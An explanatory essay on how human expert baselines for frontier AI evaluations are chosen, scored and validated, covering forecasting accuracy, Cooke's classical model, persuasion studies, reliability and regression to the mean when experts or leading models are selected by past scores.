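# Choosing and validating human expert baselines for frontier AI evaluations

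## What is an expert baseline and what is it used to claim?

An expert baseline is the measured score of a defined group of experts on the same test that an AI system takes. It helps readers interpret the AI system's score. Getting 66 questions right out of 100 can be brilliant or mediocre, depending on how hard the questions are, and the usual way to judge their difficulty is to test people who know the subject. Companies, academics and safety researchers use such comparisons to claim that an AI system "matches experts" or "exceeds human performance".

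*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human baseline on all six of its tasks. The tasks are parts of AI development, such as training a language model from scratch in 12 hours or writing the software that serves a large model to its users. The human baseline was software that people had already built, which Zhou and colleagues chose, set up and ran on the same hardware. No engineer attempted the training task in the same 12 hours. For that task, Zhou and colleagues tried two published designs, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and kept the smaller because it scored better. For a reinforcement learning task, they adapted a recipe written for eight graphics processors to run on four newer ones, replaced the program through which the model acts, and turned off a training aid that the AI agents weren't allowed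 to use.

All of this is reasonable, but it could have changed the human baseline. The engineers who wrote those recipes might have got better results from them with 12 hours to retune them for the new machine. But large communities built the software, and a lone engineer starting from the same bare code would probably not come close to matching it in 12 hours. So the result is good evidence that an AI agent can build a substitute for some human-built systems, which is how Zhou and colleagues interpret it. It is much weaker evidence about how the model compares with a human AI engineer.

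### The parts of a baseline

A baseline has six parts: a target population, the people recruited, the questions, the conditions, the scoring, and the summary figure reported alongside the model's score. Changing any of them can change the result.

The target population is the group of people the baseline represents, such as practising specialists or the best in the world. Reports often leave it vague. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, notes that AI developers sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

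Evaluators recruit the people they can find, pay and keep until the end of the study, and these people are rarely a random sample of the target population. METR is unusually open about this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, and advises readers to think of them as new hires or freelancers, who lack the context of someone already on the project.

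The people and the model should answer the same questions, which can make a baseline expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of a modest baseline for long tasks. Having two specialists do each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars. Evaluators with smaller budgets have to use fewer people, fewer questions or shorter tasks.

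Conditions include the time limit, the tools, the pay, and whether people may use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post that applies METR's method to another set of tasks, notes that METR let people use language models on one group of its tasks. AI help lets people finish sooner, so the tasks count as shorter and the model's result looks smaller. The human times for WeirdML are for a typical AI researcher without AI help, but they are a language model's estimates rather than measured times. Most baselines are reported in far less detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on tests for models that handle images and text. Only 49 give a human baseline, and of those, one states a time limit and one states the screen resolution.

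Scoring is simple when there is an answer key but much harder when someone has to judge an essay or a plan. A grader who can tell a model's prose from a person's may unintentionally score the two differently.

### Which human figure?

The summary figure is the easiest part of an expert baseline to overlook. Suppose five specialists get 52, 58, 61, 64 and 75 questions right on a 100-question test, and a model gets 66. The model is 5 points ahead of the median specialist but 9 points behind the best one. If the specialists' answers are combined by a vote on each question, and their mistakes fall on different questions, the group can outscore every member. It might score 78, which would put the model 12 points behind. The specialists' answers are the same in all three comparisons, but only the comparison with the median supports a headline that AI beats experts.

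Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 have used at least five kinds of human figure:

- A typical individual. METR takes the geometric mean (an average that a few very long times distort less) of the times in which experts completed a task, and leaves out the failed attempts.
- The best individual. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a test of skill at designing AI experiments, had at least two experts try each task and kept the best attempt.
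- A crowd median, meaning the middle answer of a group, scored as if it were one forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, set AI systems in July 2026 against the median of a group of superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.
- A contest field, where people and AI systems compete on the same questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, bots finished the second quarter of 2025 about 20 points behind professional forecasters, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 29.
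- The historical record, meaning work that people finished earlier for their own reasons. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the best of four AI agents improved on published scientific results by 10.4% on average over 20 benchmarks.

The historical record differs from the other baselines because no human took the test. It fits the strict definition of an expert baseline poorly, although reports often call it one. Its popularity is understandable because it is cheap and can represent far more labour than any evaluator could afford to buy.

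### What rests on the number

Expert baselines are most visibly used to support claims about capability. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reported that the model beat experts' solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. The model began each task with a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it, and a win meant that its final code scored higher than one stored expert solution. The result is impressive, but the count would be the same whether the expert behind a given solution had spent an afternoon or a year on it, and those would be very different findings about experts.

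The choice of baseline matters more when safety decisions depend on it. Many AI companies have committed to testing their models for dangerous capabilities, and expert performance is a natural threshold. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards once a model reaches expert level on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores 45% has reached that level if the company recruited general biologists who score 40%, but not if it recruited people who do this exact procedure every week and score 55%. The same model would get extra safeguards in the first case but not the second, so a weak baseline leads to needless caution and a very strong one leads to too little.

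McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. They also want developers to describe the human sample, how they recruited it, how they got people to perform well, what the people scored, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every item with a poor baseline, though readers would be able to see that it was poor.

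Forecasts of AI progress also rely on expert baselines, though less visibly. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how fast models were improving relative to their best experts and put that trend into an existing forecasting model, a step they call naive. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

### The Brier score

Much of the best evidence on expert performance comes from forecasting, where the usual measure is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

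Two questions are enough to show how it works. Will the central bank cut rates this month? Will the finance minister resign this year? Say that the bank cuts rates and the minister stays. Ana gave the cut 80% and the resignation 30%. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, the squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and Ana's average is 0.065. Ben gave the cut 95% and the resignation 60%. Ben's squares are 0.0025 and 0.36, for an average of about 0.181. Ben did better on the bank, but squaring makes a large miss expensive, and the minister cost Ben far more than the bank had earned. Somebody who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Some studies add up the gap for "yes" and the gap for "no", which doubles every figure, so that Ana would have 0.13.)

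A Brier score means little unless the reader knows which questions it covers. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. Forecasters can only be judged relative to others who answered the same questions, so readers need scores from groups whose ability they already have some sense of, such as the general public or intelligence analysts. Some leaderboards also convert the score to a form that is easier to read. ForecastBench uses a version adjusted for difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes it as running from 0% to 100%, with 100% for perfect forecasts and 50% for an uninformed guess.

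A small error in a human baseline can noticeably change the projected date at which models match experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute extrapolated from that rate and projected parity in late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. At that rate, the gap of 0.020 closes in about fifteen months. If the superforecasters had scored 0.089, the gap would have been 0.012 and would close in nine months, so an error of 0.008 in the human score shifts the date by roughly half a year.

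### Skill and luck in a score

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects lasting skill rather than luck. If a hundred people guess the results of twenty coin tosses, some will do far better than others, but the reliability is zero because doing well on those tosses doesn't make someone more likely to do well on the next twenty. If the same people run 100 metres, the reliability of their times is close to one.

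Nobody can observe lasting skill directly, so researchers test people twice. The retest correlation is the correlation between the same people's scores on two separate sets of tasks or in two periods. A value near 1 means that people ranked in nearly the same order both times, while a value near 0 means that the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones. When the two rounds are alike and nobody's skill changes in between, the retest correlation is a fair estimate of the reliability of a single round. When the rounds are a year apart, a low correlation is harder to interpret, because the early leaders may have been lucky or may have become less skilled.

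Longer tests are more reliable because luck tends to average out over many questions. Reliability also depends on how much the people taking the test differ in skill. A test that separates specialists from novices very well can be nearly useless for ranking the specialists, because they differ much less in skill while luck affects their scores just as much. An evaluator who picks the top few people from an already able group faces this problem.

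### Two separate questions

Arguments about whether AI has caught up with experts tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether the experts are really better than other people at the task, and whether they stay better. The second is whether the comparison measures the gap between those experts and the AI system without favoring either side. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. For example, a fair test against "experts" who are no better than anyone else would show only that a model can match ordinary people.

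Credentials do not settle who counts as an expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in those subjects, and others were superforecasters with a proven record. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. An evaluator could therefore have defended using either group as the experts on those questions. The finding does not show how much more accurate either group was than a well-read outsider.

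Critics have argued that ForecastBench's comparison is unfair, some to the humans and others to the AI systems. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with a human score collected once, in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts part of this criticism and warns that its statistical method for linking the 2024 score to the present grows less reliable with time. A reader of the institute's earlier post worried that comparing one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters was unfair to the model.

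## Who should count as an expert?

The four common ways to pick experts differ widely in how much time and work they take. Reading CVs for degrees, publications and years of experience takes almost no work. Asking people in a field whom they rate highly takes little more. Picking people by past measured performance is slow. The Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that produced the first superforecasters, scored people on more than 100 questions over about nine months before promoting the top 2%. The fourth way is a screening test with known answers. It may take only an hour or two, but someone has to write questions that experts should be able to answer and haven't seen before.

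### What each method predicts

The best comparison of these methods comes from forecasting. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gathered 89 correlations from 16 papers, most of them between some measure of a forecaster and that person's accuracy. Most were weak, with a median absolute value of 0.23, or 0.20 without the measures that were themselves based on accuracy.

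The papers used different questions and different people, so Atanasov and Himmelstein also recalculated many of the measures on one dataset, from 515 people who forecast alone in the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions at random into two halves. For any measure that depended on the questions, they calculated the measure from one half and accuracy from the other. In the table, a positive number means that people with more of the quality forecast better.

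| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness of first forecasts to the crowd's forecast | 0.52 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Reasoning and numeracy tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

To see what these numbers are worth, suppose an evaluator ranks a large group on one measure and takes the top tenth. If the scores follow a bell curve, those people average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on that measure. Their expected lead in accuracy is 1.75 times the correlation. That comes to 1.3 standard deviations for past accuracy, about 0.5 for the reasoning tests and less than 0.2 for the knowledge tests. Picking the people who rate themselves highest gains nothing. (The 0.74 is for questions drawn from the same seasons,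 and past accuracy predicts less well from one season to the next.)

Self-ratings were stable, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two halves, but people who rated themselves as more expert were no more accurate than the others.

Some earlier studies in the review found a slightly stronger link between credentials and accuracy. Education had a correlation of 0.13 with accuracy among volunteers in a later competition, but only 0.03 among workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The h-index, which summarizes a researcher's publications and citations, had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy in one study of forecasts in the life sciences and zero in another. Close knowledge of a subject can even be associated with overconfidence. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers had a worse average Brier score on studies in their own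 specialty (0.61) than on other studies (0.52), though the difference could just about be due to chance.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which followed political experts' forecasts over many years, reached a similar view. By Atanasov and Himmelstein's account, experts who thought their expertise more relevant to a question weren't significantly better calibrated (calibration is how closely probabilities match what happens). More famous experts tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Tetlock's best-known finding was that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who have one big idea. That result didn't hold in the open tournament, where the correlation was 0.08 and not significant. A trait that identifies good forecasters among professional political experts may therefore not identify them among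 volunteers.

### Reputation among specialists

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether specialists know who is good in their own field, which matters here because tournament volunteers arguably aren't real experts. Its six workshops included 123 people from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. After brief introductions, participants privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do. They then estimated five to ten facts from their field, saw one another's answers, discussed them in most cases, and answered again.

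Participants' ratings of their own status agreed closely with their peers' ratings of them. The correlation was 0.85 overall, and it was high even where most participants were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction. But status was a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between peers' ratings and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, and none of these values was statistically significant.

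Reputation probably carries some information, but much less than the participants believed. A single workshop could miss a weak correlation, because with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and a test of five or ten questions is a noisy measure of anyone's knowledge. Averaging the six workshops, weighted by size, gives a correlation of about 0.18 in favor of the highly rated, both before and after discussion. This is close to the 0.20 that Atanasov and Himmelstein found for measures other than accuracy. In five of the six workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was about as good as that of its most highly rated member, or better.

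All these correlations also compare specialists with one another, and specialists differ less from each other than from novices. A medical degree may therefore do little to identify the best of 20 physicians and still distinguish all of them from the general public. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their own area better than laypeople do. So credentials are a reasonable way to set a minimum standard, but a bad way to find the best people who meet it.

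### When there is any expertise to find

Sometimes no method of identifying experts will work because nobody in the field has much skill. The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that how well experts perform depends largely on the task. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges do well, while clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers often do badly. His explanation was that experts do better when they judge things rather than human behavior, when what they judge stays the same, when similar problems recur, when they can break a problem into parts, and when they find out whether they were right.

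Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, argued in 2009 that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and people must have long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those regularities. Either condition can fail without the other. Nobody can learn to predict a fair roulette wheel, however good the feedback. Hiring is somewhat more predictable, but recruiters never learn how the candidates they rejected would have done.

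Burgman and colleagues make the same point about feedback, noting that the usual examples of judgment improving with experience, such as weather forecasting, come from work where feedback is direct, personal and quick. They also cite evidence that experts outperform novices most on moderately difficult problems. Everyone does well on very easy problems, and even experts struggle with very hard ones.

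Before paying for experts, an evaluator should consider how much feedback people in the field get on their work. A programmer who fixes bugs sees within minutes whether the tests pass, so experienced programmers are likely to have real skill that a baseline can measure. Someone who forecasts the effects of a new technology over 20 years gets almost no feedback, so a panel of such forecasters may have impressive CVs without being much better at it than well-read outsiders.

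Skill also tends to stay within its own domain. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that being able to escape checkmate is unrelated to being able to detect fraud. Skill transfers better between neighbouring subjects. Tetlock's experts showed a correlation of 0.39 between their calibration inside and outside their specialty. Still, the safest evidence that someone is an expert at a test is how well they do on very similar questions.

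### Cooke's classical model

The most developed way to use a screening test is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk. It scores experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight in the final estimate to those who score higher. Governments and companies use it to estimate quantities that nobody can measure, such as the likely contribution of ice sheets to sea level.

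1. The analyst writes the questions of real interest and a set of seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later.
2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with even odds, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.
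3. The analyst scores calibration. Over many questions, the true answers should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much.
4. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. This stops people from doing well simply by giving enormous ranges.
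5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight at all, and the usual versions choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score.
6. The weighted average of the experts' probability distributions becomes the panel's answer to the questions of interest.

Suppose two experts, Carla and Dev, each answer ten seed questions. For Carla, one true answer falls below the low value, four fall in each of the two middle ranges and one falls above the high value, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. Dev gives much narrower ranges, and the counts are three, two, two and three. Six true answers fall outside Dev's ranges, when only about one should, so Dev's calibration score is 0.002. Even if Dev's answers count as three times as informative, Carla gets more than 99% of the weight. In practice, calibration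 affects the weights far more than informativeness, which mostly decides between experts who are both well calibrated.

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

Researchers split the seed questions to test whether the weighting helps on questions that played no part in setting the weights, because the answers to the questions of real interest rarely become known. With ten seed questions, they can set the weights on eight, score the panel on the other two, and repeat for all 45 possible splits. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for the same 33 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them, compared with 32 when the same questions were used to set the weights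 and score the panel. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights won in 42.

The gain from weighting experts by performance came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss is small, but someone who cares only about calibration would have no reason to weight experts by performance.

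Critics have found weaker results for performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the panel on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

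Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it shifts weight toward experts who were wrong about the removed question, which is the one being scored. Their example is convincing. One expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two have equal weight and the panel's combined probability of heads is 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favors heads looks four times as good on the remaining tosses, so the panel gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%.

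Even so, Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the large favorable evaluations, which measure performance with the method's own combined score. The best evidence that the experts really differ in skill comes from another test by Cooke and colleagues. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which should make no difference if good performance is luck. The differences between experts were far larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, with odds of at least a million to one against this happening by chance.

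AI evaluators could use seed questions to screen or weight the people in a baseline, but Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method as fairly demanding to run. It rewards people for knowing how uncertain they are, which suits a forecasting test better than a test of repairing software. The questions also have to be hard enough. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, the researchers planned to treat the top fifth on a 14-question knowledge test as experts, but 116 people got every question right, so the expert group had to include more than a third of the sample.

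### How the choice of experts changes the gap

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of humans on the same task. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the change in agreement relative to people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

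| Persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Representative sample of online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Experience, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinal or better at a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |

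AI won every comparison, but its lead over the debaters was little more than half its lead over ordinary online workers. The middle rows show that amateurs who had done well in three weeks of tournament rounds were about as persuasive as professionals who had held thousands of conversations. The professionals cost £140 an hour and the amateurs £24 plus bonuses. This fits the forecasting evidence that measured performance on the task is a better basis for choosing experts than a good CV.

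The groups in this comparison differed in more than skill. The selected laypeople had practised on the same platform during the tournament, while the canvassers had no live practice. The debaters chose the policy proposals that every group argued for, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid them for about eight hours of research. The ordinary laypeople got no preparation, and their bonus was at most £10. Some of the difference between 8.2 and 4.6 therefore reflects preparation and pay.

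More training didn't close the gap. Forty-three debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Their deficit against the AI systems in the same study fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table shows a smaller deficit for the uncoached debaters because it uses the AI's average over three studies.) The debaters' own improvement was only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds.

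In a separate test, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to that charity. This was as close to their real job as a typed conversation could be, yet AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. AI outperformed every group of humans that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. They add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might people whom the audience already trusts.

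### Should a benchmark without obvious experts have a baseline?

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) chose to report no human baseline in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. In their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, AI agents build 101 financial models from scratch. To pass a task, an agent must get every final answer right and break very few of more than 100 rules of good spreadsheet design. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex tool, passed 16% of the tasks.

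Poeltl and colleagues argue that a human pass rate would depend on how experienced the modellers were, how long they had, and whether a colleague checked their work. There is no standard choice of these conditions, and different choices could give very different results. They add that a reliable baseline would be expensive because it would need several qualified people per task. Instead of measuring a pass rate, they label each task by difficulty and estimate how long a human would need.

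The first argument would also rule out human baselines for persuasion, since no group of persuaders is canonical either. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with that by describing each group and reporting its result separately. A spreadsheet benchmark could likewise specify its target population, for example as modellers with at least three years' experience, working alone, with no review and a fixed time limit. Poeltl and colleagues already assume that much experience when they estimate that the longest task would take 33 hours. Readers would then know which group the pass rate describes, even though it wouldn't represent all human modellers.

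Cost is the better argument, since three modellers would need about 100 hours for that one task. A baseline on a random sample of the tasks would be cheaper, though less precise, and would help readers a great deal. Poeltl and colleagues argue that their standard is attainable because their own experts produced a correct solution to every task. But those solutions went through several stages of review, and the experts modified some of them to satisfy particular rules. A competent modeller working alone might pass 80% of the tasks, or only 16%, as the best agent did.

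## Why do people picked for past success do worse next time?

Past scores are the best guide to who will do well on a test, but the scores that get people picked overstate their skill. A very high score usually takes both skill and good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. So people picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens even when nobody has become less skilled.

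### Skill plus luck

The usual model of test scores, known as classical test theory, is a simple sum:

score = skill + luck

A person's skill is the average score they would get over endless repeats of the same kind of test. Luck is how far their score on one test falls above or below that average. It averages zero over the repeats and is unrelated to skill.

In a hypothetical forecasting tournament where higher scores are better, the average score is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so the variance is 10 squared, or 100. Because skill and luck are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. If skill contributes 65 of the 100 and luck contributes 35, the reliability is 65/100, or 0.65. In a second, equivalent tournament, the same people would have the same skill but new luck. The two sets of scores would share only the variance from skill, so the retest correlation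 would also be 0.65. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) lists both the variance ratio and the retest correlation among the standard expressions for reliability.

To estimate people's skill from a single score, a statistician can fit the straight line that best predicts skill from score. Its slope is the covariance of skill and score (a measure of how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the scores. Luck is unrelated to skill, so that covariance is just the variance of skill, and the slope is the reliability. The result is Kelley's formula, after the statistician Truman Kelley:

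estimated skill = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

For somebody who scored 74, the estimate is 50 + 0.65 × 24, or about 66. With a reliability of 1, the estimate would stay at 74, and with a reliability of zero, everybody's estimate would be 50. Luck on the next test averages zero, so 66 is also the best forecast of this person's next score.

Most people who score 74 have been lucky. A score of 74 could come from a skill of 66 and 8 points of good luck, or from a skill of 82 and 8 points of bad luck. The good and bad luck are equally likely, but if skill follows a bell curve, people with a skill of 66 are more than 300 times as common as people with a skill of 82. As Brennan notes, we can assume that luck averages zero within a group only if nobody chose the group by its scores.

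Brennan also points out that the formula, awkwardly, gives each person a separate estimate for every group they belong to. Suppose the 74 came from an intelligence analyst, and analysts average 60 on this test with the same reliability. Using the analysts' average raises the estimate from 66 to 69. An evaluator should usually pull scores toward the average of the narrowest group that is known to be relevant and is large enough to have a dependable average.

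### What happens to a top 2%

If scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff for the top 2% is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, and the people above it average 2.42. (The 2.42 is the height of the curve at the cutoff, 0.0484, divided by the share of people above it, 0.02.) On a retest, their expected average is 2.42 times the correlation between the two tests, again in standard deviations above the mean.

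| Retest correlation | Expected lead on retest (standard deviations) | Share of the original field that this would beat | Share of the group back in the top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 99% | 58% |
| 0.65 | 1.57 | 94% | 27% |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 83% | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2% |

At a correlation of 0.65, 1.57 of the 2.42 lead came from skill and 0.85 from luck. Nearly three-quarters of the group would miss the top 2% next time, but their average score would still beat 94% of the original field, and they would be far more likely to finish in the top 2% than people chosen at random. That correlation is a little below the 0.74 that Atanasov and Himmelstein found between two halves of the questions from the same forecasting seasons.

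Selection also makes it harder to rank the people who get through, since they differ less in skill. If reliability is 0.65 in the whole field, it falls to about 0.44 within the top 2%. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a classic study in which the organizational scholar James March found that the careers of Wisconsin school superintendents looked almost random. The reason may be that they had all been through a selection process that left them similar in ability. Finding the single best forecaster on a panel of proven forecasters will take many more questions than assembling the panel did.

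### A test on baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975) tried this kind of correction on 18 baseball players in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They used each player's batting average (the share of attempts that end in a hit) after 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season.

We can calculate how much players' averages over 45 attempts would vary by luck alone, just as we can for 45 coin tosses. The variance of the 18 players' averages was only about 12% larger than it would be if they were all equally good. Efron and Morris therefore moved each player's estimate most of the way toward the group average of .265, multiplying its distance from that average by 0.209. (They did the calculation on a transformed scale, where luck is about equally large for every player.) Statisticians call this shrinkage. Kelley's formula has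 the same form, with the reliability as the multiplier.

Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave better predictions for 15 of the 18 players. The top three hitters averaged .378 in their first 45 attempts, then .307 afterward. The bottom three rose from .178 to .267. It is unlikely that the best players all became less skilled just as the worst became more skilled, so most of this change was regression to the mean.

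Among the stars, the shrunken estimate was furthest off for Roberto Clemente, who started at .400. It was .290, and he actually hit .346. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, and included him to make the test harder. A version that limited how far any one estimate could move put him at .334, and was slightly more accurate over all 18 players. Shrinkage is a good policy for a group, but it can badly underrate somebody with a long record that the formula leaves out.

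### How selection moves the gap between people and AI

Selection can make an AI system look worse or better than it is, depending on whose lucky scores the comparison includes. Suppose an AI system enters the imaginary tournament and would average 70 over many rounds.

An evaluator who compares the AI system with the scores used to select the top 2% sets the human baseline too high. Those scores average 74, so the AI system, which scores 70, appears to be 4 points behind. But the same people would average only 66 in the next round, so the evaluator would report a 4-point human lead when the AI system is really 4 points ahead.

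Scoring the selected people on held-out questions fixes this. Their average of 66 is a sound baseline for those people, since their luck on the new questions played no part in choosing them. But the label "top 2%" overstates their skill. Only about 43% of them belong to the most skilled 2% of the field, because luck got some less skilled people in and kept some more skilled people out. The most skilled 2% would average 69.5 if anybody could identify them. So the AI system clearly beats the people who were available to test, and is about level with the most skilled 2%. A headline that it beats "the top 2% of forecasters" would confuse these two groups.

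When a developer or journalist quotes the score that put an AI model first on a leaderboard, that score is too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of each benchmark's tasks and ranked the models on each subset. Then they measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set, and rescaled the result to the full number of tasks. The leaders' scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the largest correction was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

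On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, two systems shared the lead with 79.2% in a snapshot from February 2026. The correction lowers both to 78.3%. In 2025 the benchmark's record rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point drop. Xu and colleagues couldn't confidently separate the top 13 of the 173 entries.

They also checked the effect directly by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and by 0.73 after the correction. (Half a benchmark has more luck in it, so the error is larger than on the full set.)

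Developers may also choose among private versions of a model before any of them reaches a leaderboard, which adds to the luck in the published score. The boost is smaller when the versions tend to get the same questions wrong, because they are lucky or unlucky together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, considered several scenarios in which a developer picks the best of 27 related versions. This raised the lead needed for a convincing win about as much as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated versions. It hardly matters for most leads, which are too small to be convincing anyway. On one public leaderboard, 391 of the 394 leads between neighboring models lacked statistical support even before accounting for selection.

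Lucky human scores make the AI system look worse and lucky AI scores make it look better, but the two effects won't necessarily cancel out. In the imaginary tournament, the human scores were 8 points too high, while the correction to the SWE-bench leaders was less than 1 point. The safe approach is to score both the humans and the AI systems on questions that weren't used to select either group.

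### Regression or real decline?

When someone scores lower on a second test by chance, the drop looks just like a loss of skill. People may be too quick to assume that skill was lost, since Hong and Henrich (2026, *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*) found in experiments that people attribute success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance. Telling the two explanations apart takes at least a third measurement, which is often enough.

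Regression to the mean lowers a selected group's average score only once, in the round after selection, while a continuing loss of skill lowers it every round. The organizers chose the group by its first score, so only that score contains more good luck than bad. If skill stayed the same, the top 2% in the imaginary tournament would average 74, then 66, then 66 again. If they were also losing 2 points of skill per round, they would average 74, then 64, then 62.

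This test works only if the same people take part in the second and third rounds. If the organizers drop whoever did badly in the second round, they have selected on luck again, and the people who remain will regress again. The test also requires a stable comparison group, because a lead can shrink when other people improve or when weak forecasters quit. The selected group must also be fairly large. With 60 people and a reliability of 0.65, luck alone could easily move the group's average by 2 points between those rounds, so a real loss of 2 points would be hard to detect.

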